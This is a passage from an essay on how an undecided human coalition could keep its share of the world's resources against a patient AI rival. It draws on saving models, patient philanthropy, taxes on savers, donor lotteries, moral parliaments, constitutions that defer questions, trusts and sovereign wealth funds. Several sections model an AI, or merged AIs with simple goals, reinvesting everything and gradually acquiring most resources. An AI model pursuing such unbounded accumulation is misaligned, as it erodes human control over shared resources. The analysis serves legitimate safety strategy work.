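Economists have a general version of this result. In 1928 Frank Ramsey suggested that if some people are more patient than others, the patient ones will end up with all the capital while everyone else lives at subsistence level. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this conjecture in which the most patient households own all the capital and the others live on their wages.

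If one family will postpone spending for a return of 3% a year and its neighbours want 5%, then at an interest rate of 4% the family saves and the neighbours run down their savings. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less to output, so the interest rate falls until it reaches 3%. The family then stops adding to its fortune, but 3% is too low for the neighbours, who keep drawing down their savings until they own nothing.

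The proof assumes that each household's impatience never changes, that people can't borrow against future wages, and that nobody thinks about how their own saving affects the interest rate. Other models relax some of these conditions:

- In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), impatience varies and people take account of one another's saving. Everyone keeps some capital.
- Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a steady arrival of new people who own nothing. Depending on the details, the most patient may own all the capital or may share it with others.

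Neither change helps much against an AI that saves everything, however rich it gets. The coalition also might not have wages to live on. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that once machines can do all the work, a shortage of workers will no longer reduce the return on extra capital, so saving will stop pushing interest rates down and wages up. In their scenario, nearly everything eventually belongs to people who start out richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and can bind their heirs to do the same. They make no claim about when this will happen.

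Patient savers haven't taken over the world. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 conversation with the two economists, Patel argued that a few people who wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake would be enough for this to happen. Imas answered that most people eventually stop wanting more wealth, and that rich industrialists have tended to build libraries. Trammell thought that such savers already existed, but that their children squandered their fortunes or their foundations spent them. An AI with a fixed goal needn't have children, grow old or want to give its wealth away.

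So Christiano is right if the coalition divides its wealth once and reinvests all the returns on the part set aside for the future. If it keeps spending half of all its returns, it gives up further growth every year.

### Giving now or giving later

Some people who want to help others as much as possible save their money to give later. Trammell calls this *patient philanthropy*. He starts from the premise that most people discount the future, so they spend sooner than someone who doesn't would want.

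Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for how fast to spend a fund. Let *r* be the interest rate, δ the rate at which the owner discounts the future, and γ a measure of how quickly extra spending loses its value. The best fraction of the fund to spend each year is

(*r*γ − *r* + δ) / γ.

If an owner doesn't discount the future at all (δ = 0), *r* is 6% and γ is 2, the formula gives 3%, half the return. A γ of 2 means that someone who spends twice as much gets only a quarter as much benefit from one more pound. The coalition that fell behind in the growth example could therefore be perfectly patient. It loses ground because it thinks richer people in the future will need each pound less, while its rival wants as much as it can get.

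If γ is 1, the best fraction equals the discount rate. An owner who doesn't discount the future should then spend nothing this year, and the same reasoning applies every year after. The model has no best plan for this owner, because waiting a little longer always looks better.

When two funders support the same cause, differences in patience matter even more. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, the less patient funder pays for everything at first and the more patient one pays for everything later. The less patient funder has an advantage because it can spend quickly, knowing that the other will take over. Others may therefore rely on a coalition known for its patience to provide for the future, and spend more on themselves.

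In a forum answer, Trammell guessed that a patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, typically impatient donor should wait about fifty years before starting to spend. Someone who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years, until the fund was a large fraction of the world's wealth. He added that the fund would probably never reach that size, though waiting would still have the best expected result. He also said that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if we have only weak duties to future generations.

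*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies the idea to giving cash to the poor. Shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while the income threshold for the poorest tenth of the world's people has grown by about 2.6% a year over the last 35. If a gift's benefit is proportional to its size divided by the recipient's income, a small donation invested in shares for fifty years would do about 3.5 times as much good as the same donation given today.

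In the comments, readers discussed the risk that a donor might lose the money, perhaps because a government seizes it or new trustees change its purpose. The author suggested treating a 1% yearly risk of loss as a lower return, 4.2% instead of 5.2%. One commenter also doubted that an extra pound loses value so slowly as people get richer. The author noted that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, sometimes uses a higher γ of 1.59, which makes the value fall faster.

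| Benefit of giving in 50 years, compared with giving today | No risk of loss | 1% yearly risk of loss |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| γ = 1.59 | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

With both changes, waiting gains nothing, and it carries other risks. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* mentions that humanity might destroy itself before the fund pays out, or that people might become so rich that they no longer need it. The best opportunities might also disappear, although GiveWell's list of charities that it thought at least five times as good as cash grew from three in 2015 to seven in 2018.

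Early gifts can grow too. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a case in which a donor gives $10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7% a year. By 2126 they would have $8.68 trillion, as much as the donor would have had by investing it at the same rate. Most poor people would spend much of the money on food, roofs and school fees, but this spending can also bring returns, since a child who eats properly may earn more later.

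A philanthropist need not care who owns the $8.68 trillion, but a coalition that wants to decide later how to use the money does, because the recipients will make that decision instead. The coalition would still rather the recipients own it than a rival, and if its members trust most people to reflect reasonably well, they may see the gift as only a small loss.

Not all patient people want to save. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* offers the guess that people who care about the distant future should mostly spend now, even if they expect the most important events to be far off, but it doesn't present this advice as robust.

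None of these calculations helps the daughter in the opening example, because they assume that a person in fifty years can replace a person today, which she doesn't accept.

### A fixed budget for the present

Suppose the coalition in the growth example puts half its capital into a separate fund and spends the income from that fund on the present. In the first year it spends the same amount as before, 3% of its wealth. But the other half, 49.5 units, grows at the full 6%, as fast as the AI's 1 unit, so the coalition always holds about 98% of the resources devoted to the future.

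The saving comes from holding the budget constant. In the original example, spending rose with wealth, so after 153 years the coalition was spending about 99 times as much on the present as at the start. If the budget has to rise at some rate *g*, the fund needs 3% / (6% − *g*) of the coalition's capital to keep paying forever.

| Yearly growth of the present budget | Capital the fund needs | Retained share, starting from 99% | Retained share, starting from 50% |
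|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 99% | 67% |
| 1% | 60% | 98.5% | 57% |
| 2% | 75% | 97% | 40% |
| 3% | 100% | 0% in the end | 0% in the end |

A large majority can therefore indefinitely keep spending generously on urgent needs if the budget for them grows clearly more slowly than its capital. A coalition with half of all resources would need to keep that budget almost flat or start with a smaller budget.

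Keeping this spending flat may be difficult, because there will be more people and they will expect more as the world gets richer. The coalition can make this easier by starting with problems it can end for good. Eradicating smallpox, for example, ended the need to pay for treating it. The coalition can also look for suffering that other funders ignore, since Trammell's model suggests they will already be covering the popular causes.

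A ceiling also means turning people away. When the fund runs out in November, the coalition will have to refuse someone it could afford to help. It could make exceptions for emergencies, but there will be one every year, so it could exceed the ceiling every year. It might let people who depend on the fund help set its size, which would partly answer King's complaint about timetables. They would probably vote for a larger budget, and the coalition should consider that before promising them a say.

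### Taxing savers

Christiano suggested that a majority could take back some of the AI's advantage by taxing savers. In the growth example, a yearly tax of 3% on the AI's wealth would cut its growth from 6% to 3%, the same as the coalition's, so its share would never rise above 1%. The majority could also tax everyone's wealth at that rate and divide the revenue equally among humans. Humans would pay most of this tax, since they own nearly everything, but as a group they would get it all back along with the AI's payments.

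Only a majority can use this remedy. If the deferring coalition is a thrifty minority, a majority that prefers to spend could use the same tax against it. A rule that forces funds to spend a minimum each year can be just as harmful. Trammell found that such a rule can harm a very small, unusually patient funder nearly as much as losing the entire fund. A later section discusses the benefits of such rules.

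The choice of tax also matters a lot. Trammell and Patel point out that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving in their model. But a rival that never consumes would never pay it, while the coalition would pay whenever it spent money on present needs. They also favour taxing large inheritances, because people save partly for their own old age and often die with money left over. An inheritance tax would never apply to an owner that doesn't die.

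That leaves a tax on capital itself. Economists usually object that it discourages saving. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that the best rate depends on when it is chosen. Before anyone has saved, a well-known theorem implies that the best rate is zero. Once all saving decisions have been made, the tax can no longer discourage them, and the argument for zero loses its force. Real governments are always somewhere between these two points, and savers who expect a tax will change their plans. A majority might welcome its rival saving less, but the tax would also discourage its own members from building up the capital they need to compete. Economists responding to Trammell and Patel also ask who bears such a tax, which is one of several questions that Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found mixed together in the essay.

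Moving capital abroad is the simplest way to escape a tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who responds to a tax in one by putting all new investment into the other. At an interest rate of 5%, the untaxed country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after around a decade. At 100%, which they consider possible when robots build robots, this would take a year. Capital might also move to international waters or outer space, where no country could tax it. A country that attracted enough capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and nobody could then punish it for refusing to join the tax.

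They hope that AI might make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous. A majority would have the best chance if it agreed on the tax before returns rose and before anyone had a haven to protect. It would also have to act on a threat that was hard to see, because in the growth example the AI takes about 55 years to go from 1% to 5%.

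## Keeping an undecided coalition together

Taylor's theorem works by splitting a majority into teams, each as large and as well organized as its rival. In Christiano's opening case, each of the 99 human teams holds 1% of the world's resources, roughly what 80 million average people own. Those people would have to act as one without having agreed on their goals.

### Why simple goals merge more easily

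Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. They can write down a single goal that gives some weight to each, build a new AI to pursue it, and hand over everything they own. Neither has to supervise the other afterwards, because the new AI's goal already includes the weights they agreed on. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano suggests that some actors, especially AIs, may have values that are easy to state and reason about, which may make it easier for them to join forces.

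Two groups that haven't decided on their values can't write down a shared goal for a coalition to pursue. If they set up a mining company together, they need rules about who runs it, who owns its earnings and who settles disputes over unforeseen uses. Each also has to worry that the other will reach conclusions it hates. So they may stay separate, each paying for its own research, factories and guards. AIs with 1% of the world's resources could therefore form one very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 others like it.

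Christiano pointed out that the size of the efficiency gain from merging limits the damage. Suppose merging makes the AIs' resources *e* times as productive, while humans gain nothing. Humans, who start with 99% of resources, then end up with 99 / (99 + *e*) of the total. If *e* is 2, they lose only about 1% of their starting share, and they don't fall to the opening section's threshold of 56% of that share until *e* reaches 81. If the merging coalition starts with half of everything, the other side falls to that threshold when *e* is 2.6.

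A lasting gain from merging is worse. If merging adds two percentage points to the AIs' yearly growth, the coalition with half of all resources reaches the threshold in about 48 years, and the one with 99% reaches it in about 220.

The other limit is how well undecided people can govern what they own together. Christiano thought the existing solutions were good enough that this wouldn't be a big problem.

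### Dividing, blocking and trusting

The simplest arrangement is to produce things together and divide the proceeds. For example, three groups put 50, 30 and 20 units into a project that none of them could fund alone. It grows to 300, and they take out 150, 90 and 60. Each has tripled its resources, and they can negotiate later about what to do with them. This works for money but not for things that can't be divided, such as a warship or a seat on a committee. The groups also lose the advantage of size once they divide the money. If the project can't start without the group that has 20 units, that group can hold out for more than a fifth of the proceeds.

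If the assets stay together, members can vote to overrule certain uses of them. Blocking suits a coalition that wants to wait, because resources that nobody may spend are still there next year. But it can also block the investments the coalition needs to keep up with its rivals. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of objecting to any given proposal, independently of one another:

| Objections needed to block | Proposals that pass |
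|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |

A coalition could let one or two groups block anything irreversible and decide ordinary investments by majority vote, but the groups would then argue about what counts as irreversible.

That argument needs a referee, and a trusted third party can serve as one. The third party can also hold assets that neither side would let the other hold, and release them only when both agree. The arrangement is only as reliable as the third party, which has its own views and may come to enjoy having control.

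### Drawing lots for influence

Members can also pool their resources and draw lots for control of the whole pool. Some charitable donors already do this. According to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*, Carl Shulman first explicitly described the idea in 2016, and he and Christiano ran the first donor lottery in early 2017. A lottery drawn in January 2023 had a prize of $2 million.

Suppose three donors create a pool of $100,000, and each one's chance of winning matches their contribution.

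| Donor | Puts in | Chance of winning | Expected amount to allocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,000 | 1% | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 |
| Ben | $19,000 | 19% | 19% × $100,000 = $19,000 |
| Chloe | $80,000 | 80% | 80% × $100,000 = $80,000 |

Someone who puts *c* into a pool of *P* has a *c*/*P* chance of allocating *P*, which comes to *c* on average. This doesn't depend on the other donors' values, so Ana allocates $1,000 on average even if she thinks Chloe's favourite charity is useless.

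Donors enter a donor lottery because the winner has a reason to think harder about where to give. Spending a month choosing where to send $1,000 isn't worth it, but it may be for $100,000. EA Funds' *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* gives an example in which research that doubles the value of the winner's gift doubles the expected value of every $1,000 contributed. That gain depends on the winner doing the research and finding a better use for the money.

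A lottery appeals to a coalition because nobody has to agree on values first, and the winner can run the whole pool as a single owner, much as the merged AI runs the paperclip and staple empire. Expected influence stays the same, but a ticket is a gamble, like the coin toss in the section on measuring influence. A group that doesn't yet know how much it would value extra resources should therefore be slow to buy one.

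In Christiano's more interesting version, members gather resources for a future lottery, take time to become wiser, and then bargain over how to use the universe before they know who will win. Suppose two groups have equal chances, and each values its own plan at 1, the other's at 0 and a mixed plan at 0.7. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer to commit to the mixed plan. If they wait until after the draw, the winner can get 1 from its own plan and has no reason to share.

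Christiano thought many of these arrangements would work much better among people who trust one another and expect to want roughly similar things. If a member with 5% of the pool would do something terrible with it, dividing the pool leaves the others 95% to defend themselves with. If the coalition instead holds a lottery for the whole pool, that member has a 5% chance of leaving the others with no defense, and can demand concessions now in exchange for promising to behave.

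### A parliament of moral views

Some decisions will come up before the coalition has finished reflecting, and its members will disagree about them on moral grounds. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a procedure for a single person who must act while unsure which moral theory is right, developing an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain, propose compromises and vote, and she does what they decide.

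In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of the hundred delegates in her parliament care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty think eating pork is always wrong. If Kira followed the moral theory she finds most likely, she would order the pie, which sixty delegates oppose. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which few delegates would put first but none would strongly object to.

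The delegates compromise because they use *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. Suppose 60 of 100 delegates value their own plan at 1, a compromise at 0.9 and the minority's plan at 0. Under majority rule, they would pass their own plan. Under proportional chances voting, refusing to compromise gives them an expected value of only 0.6, so they accept the compromise.

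Deciding by lottery will occasionally select something that almost everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe there will be a lottery, when in fact the most popular option wins. This works because the delegates are imaginary and can be fooled every time. Members of a real coalition would soon notice, so the coalition would have to hold the lottery to preserve the incentive to compromise.

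It would also have to allocate the seats. One way is to average members' confidence in each theory, weighted by what they contributed. If one of two members put in 70% of the resources and is 80% confident in a theory, and the other is 20% confident, the theory gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the seats. Members could revise these figures as they learn, which suits a coalition that expects to change its mind. They could also exaggerate their confidence to get more seats.

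A theory can't gain seats by treating everything as a catastrophe, which is an advantage over methods that weight theories by how much is at stake under each one. But the parliament's majority votes can form a cycle. If three theories have a third of the seats each and rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord note that settling every decision in a single bargain would remove the problem, but the bargain would be too complicated to work out. It also wouldn't suit an undecided coalition, which doesn't want to settle everything at once.

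### Constitutions that put questions off

People who write constitutions often have to govern together before they agree on what their country is for. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, checked 981 national constitutions for 120 questions that drafters might leave to later legislation, and found that 579 constitutions (59%) left at least one. Drafters defer questions because agreement is hard to reach before a deadline, and because a decision made too early may turn out to be wrong.

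Many of the questions that constitutions leave to later legislation are minor, such as legislators' salaries, but the most common one, who qualifies for citizenship, is not. Constitutions that left more questions open in this way tended to last longer, even after Ginsburg and Dixon controlled for wealth, democracy and ethnic divisions. Other differences between countries may still explain the link.

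At the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, Southern delegates accepted that Congress could regulate commerce between states by a simple majority. In return, Congress couldn't ban the import of enslaved people for twenty years. Some historians think the Southerners expected settlers to move southwest and give the South control of Congress by the time the limit expired. The settlers went northwest instead, and Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed.

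In the meantime slaveholders had gained a great deal. South Carolina alone imported about 40,000 people in the last four years before the ban, and the Constitution gave slave states extra House seats for enslaved people, who couldn't vote. The ban covered only imports. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and it took a civil war to free them. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff 2016) discusses a similar risk for courts, that putting off a hard ruling may only postpone an inevitable conflict.

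**Israel.** In June 1950 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decided to build a constitution gradually out of separate Basic Laws instead of writing it all at once. According to Lerner (2010), in *Constitution-writing in deeply divided societies*, secular leaders wanted to separate religion from the state, which religious parties opposed. Orthodox members warned that a secular constitution could start a culture war, and the leaders of a new state that had just fought its neighbours took the warning seriously.

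A loose understanding known as the religious status quo filled the gap. Religious courts kept sole control of marriage and divorce, Orthodox authorities kept a monopoly on conversion, and public institutions observed the Sabbath and served kosher food. Between 2003 and 2006, a Knesset committee tried to draft a constitution by broad consent but ended up listing the disagreements. A more recent commentary, the Center for Jewish History's *Time's Up for Israel's Permanent Constitutional Crisis*, finds the same failures throughout the country's first 75 years.

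The assembly that wrote India's constitution argued about a national language for three years. It named Hindi the official language of the Union, let English continue for official purposes, and told a parliamentary committee to review the matter after fifteen years. During those years English became more entrenched among officials and managers. After violent riots in non-Hindi-speaking states, parliament gave up on a single national language in the 1960s, and the interim arrangement became permanent.

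The assembly also postponed replacing religious family law with a common civil code. To reassure Muslims who had stayed after partition, it listed the code in the constitution as a goal that no court can enforce. In 1955 and 1956 parliament reformed Hindu law but left Muslim law, which Lerner describes as largely paternalistic, in force. The delay therefore favoured those who wanted religious family law to continue and disadvantaged women who would have gained from a common code. Parliament passed no such code in the following decades, although the state of Uttarakhand adopted its own in 2024.

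India also postponed drawing its internal borders, and in this case postponing worked. The constitution allowed parliament to redraw the states by simple majority. The government appointed a commission in 1953, and in 1956 parliament rearranged the states largely by language.

### What kept a question open

A fixed date isn't enough to ensure a decision. The American clause and India's language clause both had one, but only the American clause led to a real decision when the time came. The people who wanted a ban had grown stronger by 1808, while in India it was the people who depended on English who had grown stronger by the 1960s.

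The difference seems to depend on how the interim arrangement changes the balance of power. An arrangement that gives somebody daily authority, as Israel's did with religious courts, also gives them a reason and the means to defend it. Lerner found that drafters in Israel and India thought they were moving disputes into ordinary politics, which they expected to be more flexible. The informal arrangements that grew up there were in many ways more rigid than a written constitution. Because nobody had voted for them as a final answer, they included no procedure for ending them.

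A coalition that postpones decisions also needs someone able to make them later. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties but left the details to a law that never passed. Ginsburg and Dixon connect this failure to the gridlock that came before a coup nine years later. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 new laws from a congress so divided that no party ever won a majority. Many were never written, and presidents and courts settled the questions instead.

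Australia avoided this by writing interim voting rules that applied until parliament passed its own. Parliament took one year to replace one set of rules and seventeen to replace another, and the delay did no practical harm. But these rules were only moderately important. When a question matters more, an interim rule that people are comfortable with can remove the pressure to answer it.

An undecided coalition could make the interim arrangement expire unless members renew it. Suppose the arrangement's beneficiaries grow from 30% of the votes to 45%. If changing it takes two thirds of the votes, they can now block any change, but if renewing it takes two thirds, they need other members' votes to keep it. Ginsburg and Dixon warn that when a clause lapses and nothing replaces it, people may not know who has the authority to act. For shared assets, the coalition could agree in advance that any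 still in dispute at expiry go back to members in proportion to what they put in. Nobody would then gain a larger share by stalling, though a member who prefers division to every compromise could stall to get it.

These rules protect only people who have a vote. The American delegates bargained over the importation of enslaved people without consulting them, and Israel's non-Jewish minorities, about a fifth of the population, took no part in the constitutional debates of the first decades. A coalition that is unsure whether animals or digital minds matter could appoint someone to speak for them, with a vote to block irreversible harm. But the coalition would still choose that person, and might be tempted to pick someone who rarely objects.

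## Holding assets for purposes decided later: trusts, endowments and sovereign wealth funds

A coalition that has not yet decided on its values needs somewhere to keep its wealth, possibly for longer than any of its members will live. In English-speaking countries the usual tool is a *trust*, in which an owner hands property to trustees, who must use it for the people or purposes the owner has named. Courts can replace trustees who die or misbehave, so a trust can outlast everyone who set it up.

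An owner who hasn't decided on a purpose still has to name something. In 1804 an English judge considered a will that left money for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the Bishop of Durham most approved of. He held the gift void because it was too vague for a court to enforce, and the Lord Chancellor agreed the next year. If the will had said "charitable purposes", the bishop could have chosen among them as he liked. So the law lets people postpone choosing a purpose, provided the one they eventually choose counts as charity.

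Many purposes don't legally count as charitable. English law excludes political campaigning, for example. In a 2004 Texas case, a man had left property to grow for 346 years and then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. The court held that this wasn't charitable either, and the gift failed.

### Why the law limits accumulation

Private trusts face time limits. Sitkoff (2005) explains the traditional limit, the *rule against perpetuities*, in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*. Any future claim on the property must become definite no later than 21 years after the death of somebody who was alive when the trust began. One reason for the rule is that nobody can foresee the needs of people several generations away, so the dead shouldn't control what the living do with property.

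Peter Thellusson, a very rich merchant who died in 1797, wrote a will that complied with this rule. It put about £600,000 in trust and required the trustees to reinvest all the income for as long as any of nine male descendants lived. After the last of the nine died, the money would go to the oldest male descendant. One estimate put the final sum between £19 million and £38.4 million. According to the Ministry of Justice's notes on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), people feared that fortunes of this kind could threaten the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown.

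The courts upheld the will, but Parliament passed an Act in 1800 to prevent similar ones. Under the Act, trustees could accumulate income only for a limited period, such as the owner's lifetime, the 21 years after the owner's death, or the childhood of certain heirs.

When Thellusson's trust ended in 1856, it held less than £1 million, so it had grown by under 0.9% a year. At 5% it would have reached about £10.7 million. A fund with average returns can still amass disproportionate wealth if it spends less than everyone else, like the AI in the growth example. Sitkoff therefore isn't quite right to dismiss the fear on the grounds that a trust would have to outperform all other investments. Sitkoff also points to fees, court supervision and rules that pushed trustees into bonds and mortgages, and these seem to explain why Thellusson's trust failed. A better-run fund might avoid all three.

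The law has since loosened. By 2005, twenty US states had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts, and Sitkoff and a colleague estimated that about $100 billion had moved to those states by 2003. England's 2009 Act let private trusts run for 125 years and removed the limit on accumulating income in them.

Charitable trusts can last forever, since the public benefits from them and a regulator or attorney general can supervise them. But the 2009 Act kept a cap on accumulation only for charities, so an English charitable trust can usually accumulate income for just 21 years unless a court or the Charity Commission allows longer. The cap covers income such as rent and dividends but not rises in share prices, so a fund earning 2% in dividends and 4% in price growth could pay out all its dividends and still grow by 4% a year.

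### Changing a purpose that no longer fits

A charity that lasts forever will probably outlive its purpose. Courts deal with this through *cy pres*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under the *Montana Code Annotated 2023*, which follows a model law used in many US states, a court can redirect a charity's property in a way that fits the giver's charitable purposes if the original purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful.

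England's grounds for changing a charity's purpose are somewhat wider. According to *Cy-près powers and variation of charters*, they include cases where someone else already provides adequately for the purpose, or where it is no longer an effective use of the property. Under the *Charities Act 2011* (2011), trustees must seek a change when the case calls for one.

A Californian case shows how strict the doctrine can be. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. The shares soon rose from around $10 million to about $260 million. The foundation managing the bequest asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, where it thought the money would do more good. In 1986 the court refused, because the money could still be spent in Marin.

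A deferring coalition would have the same trouble. It could use cy pres if events made its purpose pointless, but not if it had only changed its mind.

The Cleveland banker Frederick Goff disliked leaving courts to decide whether a charitable gift could be redirected. In 1914 he set up the Cleveland Foundation, the first community foundation, to pool gifts from many donors for the benefit of the city. Its founding document let a committee redirect a gift whose purpose had become obsolete, without asking a judge. Local public officials appointed some of the committee's members, and Goff's trust company appointed the others.

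Under US tax rules, community foundations are now expected to have a *variance power*, which lets the board change a restriction that becomes "unnecessary, incapable of fulfillment, or inconsistent with the charitable needs of the community". The last ground comes close to letting a board change its mind. A coalition could copy the idea by stating a broad charitable purpose at the start and giving a named group the power to narrow it later. The coalition would then have to protect that group as carefully as its other deciders, because a rival that captured the group would get the assets too.

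### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to the coalition's plan on a small scale. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship there. Each borrower would repay a tenth of the loan every year, and the managers would lend the repayments to others.

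Franklin calculated that £1,000 earning 5% a year would grow to £131,000 in a century (£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about £131,500). Each city was to spend £100,000 of this on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years. He expected each fund to finish with £4,061,000 (£31,000 × 131), to be divided between the city and its state. In *Codicil to his Will*, he suggested bridges, baths and pavements for the first payout, but he attached no purpose to the second, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

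The table converts his forecast at the original rate, which made £1,000 worth $4,444.

| | Franklin's forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | Roughly a third of Boston's |
| After 200 years | $18 million | $4.65 million | $2.26 million |

Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in its first century instead of the planned 5%, which left it a third short of its target. In the second century it grew by about 3.9% a year.

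The loans were the weak part of the plan. Reports from 1836 and 1837, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, describe both funds. In Philadelphia, 109 of the 112 borrowers had broken the terms, and 19 had never paid anything, on loans up to 34 years old. It was possibly too late to sue over 58 of the loans. Even if everyone had paid up, the fund would have held $23,627 instead of the $39,833 it should have reached.

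Boston's treasurer had similar complaints about borrowers. Guarantors had repaid, in whole or in part, at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. But Boston had moved nearly all its money to a life insurance company that paid about 5⅓%, and the city's fund was making about one loan a year. The historian Bruce Yenawine, whom DeLeon (1993) interviewed for a newspaper column, thought this explained why the funds diverged. Boston kept the risks low and the returns high, while Philadelphia went on lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. He thought Philadelphia had come closer to what Franklin wanted.

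*The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) reports a Boston banker's rival explanation, that his city had succeeded in "keeping the politicians out". This overstates Boston's success. Franklin had named the town's nine selectmen, who were elected officials, among the fund's managers. When Boston became a city in 1822, it abolished the selectmen, and the aldermen who replaced them assumed they had inherited the job. In 1903 the state's highest court decided that they hadn't, and the next year it appointed new managers. According to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia During the First Hundred Years*, the quarrel grew partly because the fund had become large enough to interest politicians. A lawsuit by Franklin's heirs had already caused a delay. Boston opened a technical school with the money in 1908, seventeen years after the first payout fell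 due.

By then nobody needed the loans, because factories had replaced most apprenticeships. Boston had made its last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886. The managers kept investing the money, and others tried to spend it early. In 1958 the state legislature voted to give the whole fund to the technical school, which badly needed money when Americans were worried about falling behind Soviet science. The city agreed. The state and the city were the only parties due to receive the money in 1991, but the court still refused to end the trust. A 1977 bill to promise the fund to Boston University also failed. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected a last claim by the technical school and endorsed an earlier opinion that Franklin meant the money to go to "purposes chosen in 1991".

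This is the most encouraging part of the story for a coalition that defers its choice of values. The people entitled to decide how to spend the money tried to do so early, but judges with nothing to gain kept the choice open for another thirty years. The same rule would have been a serious obstacle if 1958 had been a better time to spend the money.

*Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts the combined value of the two funds at $6.5 million in 1991, against the $36 million that Franklin forecast. They did even worse as a share of all wealth. The US economy grew roughly 30,000-fold in nominal dollars between 1790 and 1990. Money growing at exactly 5% a year for 200 years would have multiplied about 17,300 times, keeping only about 58% of its starting share. If Boston had kept the 1891 payout invested and earned the same return as the rest of the fund, its money would have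 multiplied about 4,100 times and kept about 14% of its starting share. America grew unusually fast, so this is a hard test, but a rival that owned a slice of the whole economy and reinvested its profits would have kept its share.

### Norway, Alaska and Nauru

Governments that sell oil or minerals often put some of the proceeds in a *sovereign wealth fund*, a pool of investments owned by the state. Norway has the largest, which received its first deposit in 1996 and held more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) by the end of 2025. Although it is officially called the Government Pension Fund Global, it has no pensions to pay. Parliament can spend the money on anything, but only through the state budget, where voters can see it.

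Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a guideline of spending no more from the fund, on average, than its expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Governments may spend more in a recession and did so during the pandemic. No court enforces the guideline, which has lasted because the main parties support it.

A rule like this preserves the fund's purchasing power but not its size relative to the world economy. If a fund only keeps up with inflation while the world economy grows by 3% a year, its relative size falls to about 55% of its starting level in 20 years. Norway's fund has done much better than that because oil money kept coming in and stocks returned more than expected. A coalition without that kind of income would need to spend less than its real return to keep pace with the world economy.

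Norway also excludes some companies from the fund on ethical grounds, with advice from an independent council. In August 2025, after protests about the fund's investments in Israel, its manager excluded five Israeli banks and the American machinery maker Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to demolish Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was very troubled by the decision. In November the government warned that the rules might eventually force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies, and parliament suspended new ethical exclusions. A commission had until October 2026 to propose new rules.

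Norwegians agreed for two decades on how much of their sovereign wealth fund to spend, but eventually fought over what it should own. Norway could set aside the fund's ethical rules in a few days because a parliamentary majority controls them. This flexibility lets a coalition correct its mistakes, but also drop a principle as soon as it becomes expensive.

Alaska protects its savings more firmly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature can invest but can't spend. The earnings go into a separate account that the legislature can spend by simple majority. Since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend, hoped it would give Alaskans a personal reason to defend the fund.

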